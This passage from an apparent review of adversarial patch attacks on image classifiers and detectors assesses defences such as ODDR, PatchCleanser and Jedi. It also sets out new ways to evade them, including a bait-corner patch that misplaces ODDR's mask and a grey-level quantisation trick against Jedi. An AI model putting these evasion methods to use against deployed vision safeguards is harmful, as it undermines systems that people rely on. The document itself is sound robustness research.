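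The amount and variety of the training data mattered. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on APRICOT, about 1,000 photographs of printed patches, its score against AdvCloak fell from 52.21% to 43.85%. Retraining on the full benchmark raised the score to 73.16%. These results support the argument about distribution, but the defences may also have learned to recognise some shared fine texture from the new data.

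Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, measured the same problem in a simpler form. They took ten patches that other researchers had optimised against three image classifiers and pasted them onto 2,000 ImageNet and 2,000 COCO images. A pretrained network extracted features from each image, and a standard classifier used those features to detect whether the image contained a patch. They trained each detector on clean images and images with one of the ten patches, then tested it on new images with either the same patch or one of the other nine.

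| Test | COCO | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same patch, best combination | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Other nine patches, best combination | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Other nine patches with image noise, same combination | about 74% | about 71% |

Guessing would score 50% if each test had equal numbers of clean and patched images. The detectors that did best on familiar patches lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A convolutional network (VGG16) with AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, was most accurate in the first test, and a vision transformer with a linear classifier was most accurate in the second. A defence chosen for its accuracy on known patches can therefore be the wrong one, and Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect scores create a false sense of security.

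Training on one patch is a harsh test, since a real defender would use many. Accuracy also depended on which patch was used for training, reaching about 85% with the best one. But all ten patches come from one earlier collection, so a patch made by a different method could be harder to detect than these figures suggest.

A defender can also train a detector without any patches. The version of SpaNN that Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained this way had higher overall accuracy than the rival detectors in all their tests with a natural-looking patch, except those with single patches on Pascal VOC, where Themis was slightly better.

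### Printed patches in front of a camera

Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of their patches and filmed them with an iPhone 16 Pro at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and from different angles. The test has 540 frames, or 18 per patch, so no patch appears in every combination of distance, light level and angle.

The attacks were weaker at a distance. Average precision rose from about 60% close to the camera to 85% at 9 metres, presumably because a distant patch occupies too few pixels to keep its pattern. The defences did worst when the patch faced the camera within about 30 degrees, with scores 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences, which is a problem for night-time surveillance.

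Most defences that did well on digital images, including LGS and NAPGuard, also did well here. PAD was the exception because it tended to mark people as patches.

### Invisible patches in IAP

The naturalistic patches can still be seen as separate pictures within the scene. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, hide the patch in the scene itself. Their attack starts by choosing a position. For every possible position it adds up

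J / S

over the pixels that the patch would cover, and it picks the position with the highest total. J measures how much a pixel's area contributes to the correct label, and S how easily a person would notice a change there. S is low where neighbouring pixels already vary, so if grass and sky matter equally to the classifier, the attack chooses the grass.

The patch begins as an exact copy of the pixels it replaces. The attack then adjusts it in small steps to raise the score of the chosen label and lower the score of the correct one, with a penalty for visible changes. It alters brightness more than base colour, because people are less sensitive to brightness. It stops when the classifier reaches 90% confidence in the chosen label or after 1,000 steps.

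Dutta and Zhang showed pairs of clean and attacked images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants identified the attacked image in 4.2% of cases when it was made with IAP, and in 94.5% when it was made with MPGD, a simpler attack that changes each pixel in the patch by at most 16/255.

The next table gives attack success rates on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and the target label "toaster". Without a defence, all five attacks succeed more than 93% of the time. DiffPAD is another defence based on a diffusion model, and Digital Watermarking is the early method that erases influential regions.

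| Defence | IAP | MPGD | GDPA | LaVAN | Google patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 78.6 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 46.8 |
| Digital Watermarking | 89.8 | 79.0 | 1.3 | 54.0 | 1.4 |
| DiffPAD | 98.6 | 92.1 | 52.1 | 39.8 | 33.2 |
| DIFFender | 99.8 | 95.7 | 57.0 | 53.2 | 35.5 |
| Jujutsu | 99.8 | 95.1 | 94.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| SAC | 100 | 11.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Dutta and Zhang made these patches in advance using only an undefended ResNet-50. IAP therefore beats all six defences without being tuned to any of them, and an attacker who tuned it to a defence could do at least as well.

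Jujutsu fails because IAP fits each patch to one image, so the patch may not fool the network when the transplant test moves it to another image. GDPA also makes a separate patch for each image and gets past Jujutsu almost as often. Many of the other defences look for a region that dominates the network's attention, but in about 70% of IAP images, the point of highest attention lies outside the patch.

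Jedi does best but still stops only about a fifth of the attacks. IAP tends to place patches in textured areas, which have high entropy, so Jedi may sometimes paint over the patch because it flags such areas whether or not they contain one.

ODDR would probably perform poorly too. The IAP patch keeps much of the original texture and colour, so its fragments may not rank among the most unusual in the image. It also measures 84×84 pixels, or 14% of the image, and ODDR's largest mask would cover only 35% of the patch.

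The attack is practical only in some settings because of the patch's size and because each patch is tailored to one image. An attacker needs the image in advance. Computing the patch then takes about 19 seconds on a data-centre GPU when the target is Swin Transformer Base, one of the four classifiers in the study. The attack therefore suits a photograph uploaded to a face-recognition service better than a sticker in the street, though printed IAP patches still succeeded in 70% of trials on average.

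### What a proof adds

Each of these tests covers only particular patches, and a new patch could always be more effective against the defence. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving a guarantee that holds for every patch up to a given size, whatever it looks like. *PatchCleanser* (2021) provides such a guarantee for image classifiers by covering parts of the image and checking whether the predicted label changes.

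The defender first builds a set of masks such that at least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and the masks move in steps of s pixels, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. On a 224×224 image, a patch with 2% of the area is about 32 pixels wide. Six mask positions in each direction give steps of 33 pixels and 36 masks of 64×64 pixels. The defence then works as follows:

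1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 results. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every mask in the set as a second one. If the label never changes, it returns that minority label.
3. If no minority label passes this check, it returns the majority label.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, no patch within the size limit can make the defence return a wrong label. In each round, at least one mask covers the patch and restores the correct label, so a wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round and a wrong minority label can't pass the second. If the correct label is in the minority, the first-round mask that covers the patch still gives that label under every second mask, so the defence returns it instead of the wrong majority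 label.

The defender can run this test on any labelled image without making a patch. With 36 masks, it takes at most 666 different masked images. On ImageNet, 62.1% of the images pass for a square patch covering 2% of the area, while accuracy on clean images is 83.9%. The gap is large because two masks can hide much of the picture, 16% in the example above, which may include all of a small object. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still treats PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single labels.

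PatchCleanser's 62.1% is a lower bound on its accuracy under the strongest possible 2% patch, while ODDR's 79.1% against the Google patch is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the strongest possible attack. PatchCleanser's worst-case accuracy therefore lies between 62.1% and its clean accuracy of 83.9%. ODDR scored 73.1% against GDPA with the same classifier, so its worst-case accuracy lies between zero and about 73%. These ranges overlap, so either defence could be better. The two defences were also tested with different classifiers and patch sizes, and ODDR's smallest patch covers 2.9% of the image.

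Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare ODDR with two older certified defences, which score 35.02% and 30.96%. They concede that the comparison is unfair but still conclude that certified defences have practical limitations. PatchCleanser, another certified defence, guarantees an accuracy about twice as high as either score.

The guarantee covers only one square patch, up to the size the defender assumed, although the method can be extended to other shapes and to several patches with extra computation. A guarantee for patches of up to 2% of the image would not cover an IAP patch that fills 14% of it, but would cover an equally invisible patch of 32×32 pixels.

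For object detectors, Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences against actual T-SEA patches, so their scores can be compared with those of the other defences. On YOLOv3 with one patch, ObjectSeeker reached 69.16% and DetectorGuard 68.50%, about the same as Jedi's 68.37% and well below NutNet's 87.42%. With two patches, ObjectSeeker's score fell by only 0.25 points, compared with 4.18 for Jedi, but the number of masks ObjectSeeker has to try grows exponentially with the number of patches.

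## Attacks designed against the defence

The tests so far give only an upper bound on ODDR's accuracy. An attacker who knows that ODDR runs before the classifier may be able to push accuracy much lower, and only an adaptive attack, which targets both the model and the defence, can show how much lower. Such attacks are hard to build, and a badly built one makes a weak defence look strong. Many defences have passed their designers' own adaptive tests and then failed when other researchers attacked them.

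### How to attack a model and its defence together

An attacker normally tunes a patch P by following the gradient of the loss L(f(x′), y), where x′ is the patched image, f the model and y the correct answer. If a cleaning step D runs first, the loss becomes L(f(D(x′)), y), and the chain rule splits its gradient into three factors:

∂L/∂P = ∂L/∂D · ∂D/∂x′ · ∂x′/∂P

The middle factor is often useless to the attacker. Suppose D blacks out any region with an anomaly score above 0.5, and the patch scores 0.70. Reducing the score to 0.69 doesn't change the cleaned image, so the derivative is zero and the attacker gets no indication that lowering it to 0.49 would save the patch. Isolation forests, DBSCAN and counts of grey levels all involve abrupt steps like this.

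Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) offer a way round the problem, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass to get the true loss, but replaces D with a similar, smoother function when computing the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, because a cleaned image usually looks much like the original. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but many small steps in roughly the right direction are often enough for the attack to succeed.

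The identity function is a poor replacement for a defence that finds and erases a patch. It helps the attacker adjust whatever gets through D, but not make D miss the patch in the first place. For that, the attacker can add a second term and maximise

E[ L(f(D(x′)), y) − λ·S(x′) ]

where S is a smooth substitute for the anomaly score and λ sets how much evasion counts. Soft cuts could provide such a substitute for an isolation forest. An ordinary cut sends a fragment to the right if its value v exceeds the threshold t. A soft cut sends a share of 1/(1 + e^(−(v − t)/τ)) to the right and the rest to the left. With v = 0.6, t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, that share is 73%. The average path length then changes gradually with every pixel, and its gradient shows how to make the patch harder to isolate.

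ODDR grows a new forest at random for every image, so a patch that evades one forest may not evade the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many forests, just as Brown and colleagues averaged over positions and angles.

Athalye and colleagues also list ways to tell whether an attack is working properly. Many small steps should do more damage than one large step, and an attack with gradients should beat one without. Relaxing the limits on the attacker should raise the success rate until it reaches 100%. This last check is easy with patches, because a patch that fills the whole picture can be a photograph of a toaster. If the optimiser fails with a patch that large, the optimiser is at fault. An adaptive attack has also failed if it does less damage than the ordinary patch.

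### Defences that passed their own tests

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on gradients that an attacker couldn't use. The team broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of the six transformed each image before classification, for example by rebuilding it from pieces of clean photographs. When the team replaced this transformation with the identity function in the backward pass, the defence's accuracy fell to 0%.

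Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already defeated ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, mostly by writing a new loss function for each. Three of the ten used principal components, the directions in which a set of images varies most. One of these looked for unusual weight on the weakest components, a premise close to the one behind DefensiveDR. Attacked images did show this unusual weight on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only because the attacks changed pixels at the border of the image, which clean digits almost never touch. The effect disappeared on small colour photographs.

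Carlini and Wagner also concluded that detectors working directly on pixel values were too simple to withstand strong attacks. ODDR's forest works on pixel values too, but the comparison is imperfect. Carlini and Wagner's attacks spread small changes over the whole image, and such changes are presumably easier to hide than a patch.

The closest precedent for patches is in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), where Chiang, Ni and colleagues attacked LGS and Digital Watermarking, the early defence that erases influential regions. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images classified correctly.

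| Defence | Does the attack include the defence? | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | no | 78 | 75 | 71 |
| LGS | yes | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Digital Watermarking | no | 56 | 49 | 45 |
| Digital Watermarking | yes | 13 | 8 | 5 |

LGS did at least as well against the ordinary attack here as in its original tests, so Chiang and colleagues evidently ran it correctly. It gave almost no protection against the adaptive attack. At all three patch sizes, it scored only a few points higher than the undefended classifier in the 2018 experiments.

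Naseer and colleagues had tested LGS with BPDA themselves in 2018 and found it the most resistant of the defences they compared. The two teams both attacked LGS through its cleaning step but reached opposite conclusions.

Published defences are often broken later by stronger attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences, even though the designers of each had attempted an adaptive evaluation. They found no single recipe that works against every defence. They advise attacking the whole pipeline, keeping the attack as simple as possible, and checking that a lower loss means a more successful attack. How much an adaptive test shows about a defence therefore depends on the strength of the attack.

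### Giving the patch ordinary colours

In ODDR's main adaptive test, the attacker tries to get a patch past the isolation forest. The forest has no gradients to follow, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a substitute goal. They averaged the means and standard deviations of random clean-image fragments and kept the patch's own values close to those averages. The patch's mean could differ from the fragments' by up to 0.5, and its standard deviation had to be between one and two times theirs.

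Without a defence, the resulting patch lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 78% to 73%. With ODDR, accuracy was 76%. The next table compares these results with those for the ordinary attacks on the same classifier.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Accuracy without a defence | Accuracy with ODDR |
|---|---|---|
| LaVAN | 10.2 | 70.2 |
| GDPA | 55.8 | 72.6 |
| Shape Matters | 16.4 | 72.8 |
| Google patch | 38.8 | 75.6 |
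| Adaptive patch | 73 | 76 |

The adaptive attack did less damage than any of the four ordinary ones, with or without ODDR. An attacker who knew how ODDR works would still do better to use LaVAN. The test therefore fails the most basic check, that an adaptive attack should be at least as strong as ordinary ones, and its 76% result is very weak evidence of how ODDR would cope with a competent adaptive attacker.

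Even the 5-point drop without a defence may overstate the patch's strength. Any opaque square hides part of the picture, so a plain one would also reduce accuracy somewhat. A control with an unoptimised square of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the pattern.

It is also unclear whether the patch got past the forest. If ODDR had missed it, accuracy with the defence should have been about 73%, or slightly lower because of false alarms. The measured 76% suggests that ODDR still weakened some of the patches, but the difference may be chance, since 3 points is only 30 images in a sample of 1,000.

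The paper says the attack was weak because the patch had to look normal, and supports this with a second plot of Mahalanobis distances. The ordinary patch had produced a separate peak, but with the adaptive patch that peak merged into a single long-tailed distribution. However, a patch can look normal by this measure and still be easy for the forest to isolate.

The constraint shouldn't weaken a patch this much. A 38×38 colour patch has 4,332 values, and matching the mean and spread of each colour channel restricts only six summary numbers. Many patterns satisfy the limits, including any rearrangement of a patch's pixels. The paper doesn't give the scale of the pixel values, which determines how strict the limits are. A tolerance of 0.5 allows almost any average brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, but only half a grey level of difference on a scale from 0 to 255.

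The limits also have little to do with how ODDR decides what to flag. ODDR flags the 15% of fragments that are easiest to isolate, so a fairly unusual patch can still escape if enough of the scenery is more unusual. Fragments with middling values at most positions are the hardest to isolate, but the lower limit on the standard deviation rules out the flattest patches of this kind. A more direct constraint would keep each pixel within, say, the middle 80% of fragment values at that position.

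### Estimating the gradient from queries

Another of ODDR's tests uses a zeroth-order attack, which needs only the output of a system and no gradients. The attacker adds a small random change u to the patch, then subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses:

∇L ≈ [ L(P + δu) − L(P − δu) ] / (2δ) · u

An attacker can compare the loss after adding a change to the patch with the loss after subtracting it. If adding the change raises the loss more, the attacker moves the patch in that direction. This method suits attacks on a defence like ODDR because the attacker can treat the isolation forest, mask, dimensionality reduction and classifier as a single black box.

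However, the published algorithm takes only a classifier f as input and computes the loss from f(x + M·P), with no mention of ODDR. Taken literally, this is a slower way to find an ordinary patch, not an adaptive attack. It would be adaptive if f included ODDR as a first step, but f is defined only as a function from images to class probabilities, which could describe either. The formula also adds the patch to the pixels underneath, whereas the usual attack replaces them. The description doesn't give the number of steps, the step size or the resulting accuracy, so it can't support a conclusion about robustness.

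The number of steps matters because each step of a zeroth-order attack is slow. A random direction in a space of 4,332 values typically has a cosine of about 0.015 with the true gradient, so a good estimate takes thousands of directions, each with two queries. At 0.053 seconds per query for ODDR and ResNet-50 together, 4,332 directions take nearly eight minutes for one step on one image. An attacker could reduce this time by optimising a coarse patch of 10×10 coloured blocks, which has only 300 values.

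The forest also adds noise. If the two queries in a pair build it from different random seeds, the difference between their losses may come from the seeds rather than the change to the patch. An evaluator can use the same seed for both queries, then average over several seeds. δ can't be too small either, because a very small change to the patch rarely alters which fragments ODDR flags.

### Can a patch survive the compression?

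ODDR's remaining test targets the SVD step. The attacker compresses the patch with SVD at every training step, hoping the finished patch will withstand compression. According to the paper, the patch still loses its effect once ODDR compresses it.

But the patch was trained against a much milder defence than the one it then faced. Training used a loss of only 1% of the information, while ODDR discards 15% to 30% in its main experiments. If information is measured by the sum of the singular values, a 1% loss removes about 0.1% of the variance in a 50×50 patch of random pixels, while ODDR's settings remove 8% to 22%.

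The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that adaptation should fail, because SVD computes new components for each input and the attacker can't prepare for any particular set. This doesn't follow, because the same window always gives the same components. Truncated SVD also has a well-defined gradient as long as the weakest component it keeps is stronger than the strongest one it drops. Standard machine-learning software can compute that gradient, so the attacker doesn't need BPDA for this step. The remaining variation comes from the scenery, which attackers already handle by averaging over many images.

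A patch can be immune to truncation. Suppose the mask lies entirely inside the patch, and a colour channel of the masked window has four components with strengths 25, 8, 8 and 8. The first three add up to 41 out of 49, or 84%, so ODDR has to keep all four to reach 85%. Because SVD computes the components from this window, keeping them all reproduces it exactly.

At a setting of 70%, ODDR would keep only three of the four components, so the attacker would need a simpler patch or a different balance of strengths. If the mask includes scenery, the scenery's components mix with the patch's. Plain scenery should interfere little because it needs few components, but foliage might interfere more.

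It is unclear whether such a simple patch can fool a classifier. A 50×50 matrix with four components has 4 × (50 + 50 − 4) = 384 independent values, compared with 2,500 for an unrestricted one. This restriction may weaken the attack considerably. An experiment could test this by building the patch from a few components and optimising those directly.

### Moving the mask instead of hiding the patch

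In all three tests, the attacker tries to make the patch less conspicuous or less fragile. An attacker could instead exploit the way ODDR centres a single mask, at most 50 pixels wide, on the highest-scoring fragment of each cluster.

An attacker could fill one 20×20 corner of a 50×50 patch with the most extreme pattern possible, as bait. If the fragment on that corner gets the highest score, the mask is centred there, 10 pixels from two edges of the patch. The mask reaches 25 pixels in each direction, so it covers 35×35 pixels of the patch, or 49%. ODDR leaves the other 1,275 pixels, an L-shape, unchanged even if it flags every fragment there, because all these fragments belong to the same cluster. The L-shape has almost the area of a 36×36 square. The ordinary 38×38 Google patch, only slightly larger, reduces ResNet-50's accuracy to 38.8% without a defence.

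This attack would need very little stealth. The bait uses 16% of the patch, and the rest can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, as long as it doesn't score higher than the corner. The attacker would optimise the L-shape with the mask in place, so that it works without the compressed part. The attack might still fail in practice, for example if the forest often selects another fragment.

An attacker could try the simpler option of placing an unmodified LaVAN patch in the corner of an image, because ODDR's cluster filter can reject a small patch there. Results by patch position would show whether the real software has this gap.

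PatchBlock seems even more exposed to bait because it flags only 1% of its windows. With a stride of 10 pixels, a 224×224 image would give 324 windows, and PatchBlock would flag three of them. Because neighbouring windows overlap, one harmless but very unusual object elsewhere in the scene could take up all three. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers may reduce PatchBlock's margin of robustness, but neither the preprint nor the published version reports a test against one.

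### Does evading detection weaken the attack?

Defenders can reasonably reply that if a patch works because it is unusual, making it less unusual will also make it less effective. An attacker could then evade the defence only with a patch that does little harm.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for this. They took the AdvYOLO attack and added SpaNN's detection score to its loss:

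loss = (1 − γ)·(attack loss) + γ·(average detection score)

The weight γ sets how much the attacker prioritises evading SpaNN. At γ = 0 the attacker ignores SpaNN, and at γ = 0.95 evasion counts for almost everything. Five patches were trained for each of seven values of γ and tested on the INRIA dataset. Patches that evaded SpaNN better were worse at fooling the undefended detector. Once evasion began to work, the attack's effectiveness fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate.

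This is a better design than ODDR's because it includes the ordinary attack at γ = 0 and shows how results change as the attack approaches full stealth. It could still understate the attacker's strength. Suppose SpaNN raises an alarm at a score of 0.5. A patch that scores 0.45 already evades detection, but lowering the score further still reduces the loss, so the attacker may weaken the patch unnecessarily. A penalty of max(score − 0.5, 0) would avoid this because it would be zero below the threshold. SpaNN's thresholds and clustering also lack useful gradients, so the result depends on how well the attack approximates them.

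Measuring effectiveness and detection separately doesn't show how often a patch both fools the detector and evades SpaNN, which is what an attacker cares about most. If a patch fools the detector in 30% of all images and SpaNN flags 60% of all images, the patch could do both in anywhere from 0% to 30% of them.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tried the same patches on other defences. The detection rates of Jedi and Themis fell much further than in their own adaptive tests, although nobody had optimised the patches against them. The versions of Jedi and Themis used here can't be expected to detect a patch that fails to fool the model, so their detection rates fall automatically as the patches get weaker. The larger drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the original tests were too weak. NAPGuard looks for the patch itself, and its detection rate held up for most values of γ before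 dropping sharply at 0.95.

### Adaptive tests in the common benchmark

Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on all nine uncertified defences in their benchmark. For five, they repeated the attack from the paper that introduced each defence. For Adyolo and NAPGuard, they added the defence's output to the attacker's loss, and for LGS and PAD they designed indirect attacks. The table shows the cases they explain.

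| Defence | Attack | Result | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | Penalise differences between neighbouring pixels | Easier to bypass | Only some patches need sharp edges |
| Jedi | Repeat the original paper's attack | Relatively robust | Patches with low entropy are weaker |
| Z-Mask | Repeat the original paper's attack | Relatively robust | Patches that cause less over-activation are weaker |
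| PAD | Make the patch match its surroundings | Largely unaffected | Gradients are hard to optimise through its segmentation model |
| DIFFender | Repeat the original paper's attack | Less affected than NutNet | The diffusion model's randomness complicates training |

The explanations for Jedi and Z-Mask describe a trade-off between stealth and strength, while those for PAD and DIFFender describe an attacker who couldn't get the optimisation to work. Athalye and colleagues warned against counting failed optimisation as robustness, since a better approximation may remove the obstacle later. PAD's segmentation model is a neural network and has gradients, so the way PAD selects and combines its masks presumably breaks the gradient. To handle DIFFender's randomness, an attacker has to average over many runs, which is slow because each run takes about 12 seconds per image. The computing time will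 deter some attackers, but it will fall as computers get faster.

NutNet's small autoencoder is easy to differentiate, so an attacker can test it thoroughly. DIFFender may look more robust than NutNet only because attacking it properly takes more work. The same could be true of ODDR, which combines a random forest, a ranking, a cluster filter and a movable mask.

Repeating the original papers' attacks makes the comparison reproducible, but it carries over any weakness in those attacks. This favours defences whose designers tested them against weak attacks.

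### Testing whether the trade-off is real

The claimed trade-off may not hold for Jedi. Strong patches may well need disorder, but Jedi measures disorder by counting grey levels, and an attacker can reduce that count without making the pattern simpler. If a patch contains only 16 grey levels, the entropy of any window inside it is at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, below every fixed threshold that Tarchoun and colleagues tried. Rounding a pixel to the nearest of 16 evenly spaced levels changes it by at most 8 out of 255, which a patch that survives printing and changes in lighting should easily tolerate. For a colour patch, the attacker would choose colours whose grey values fall on the 16 levels.

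This trick could work only on digital images, because a camera's blur and noise would restore the missing grey levels. Resizing the patch would also restore them. Experiments would have to show how well the trick works even on digital images. But it illustrates why a failed attack on entropy doesn't prove that patches need high entropy as Jedi measures it, because the attacker may have lowered entropy in a way that weakened the patch more than necessary.

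The evidence for a real trade-off is stronger when a calculation predicts it. For classifiers that average their final feature map, Yu and colleagues derived how large a patch's effect on the feature vectors must be, under simplifying assumptions. An attacker can't avoid this requirement by using a better optimiser. Their clipping step is also easy to differentiate, so they could compute the attack's gradients directly through it. ResNet-50 still classified 59.6% of images correctly under the Google patch. An independent attack might lower that figure, but hidden gradients probably don't explain it.

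The trade-off between stealth and strength applies only to a patch of a given size and shape. An attacker can often make a stealthy patch larger or less general instead of weaker. The invisible-patch attack by Dutta and Zhang uses a large patch that works on only one picture, and it still usually succeeded, even against Jedi.

ODDR's published mean-and-spread test covers a single setting, at which the patch had already lost nearly all its strength. The test could be extended to check for a trade-off between disguise and strength. The evaluator would start with no limits on the patch, which should reproduce the ordinary attack and its 38.8% accuracy on the undefended ResNet-50. If it doesn't, the optimiser needs fixing. The next step would be to tighten the limits gradually and measure accuracy with ODDR running at each setting. The most dangerous patch is probably at an intermediate setting,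 where it is disguised just enough to escape the quota of flagged fragments but still strong enough to change the label.
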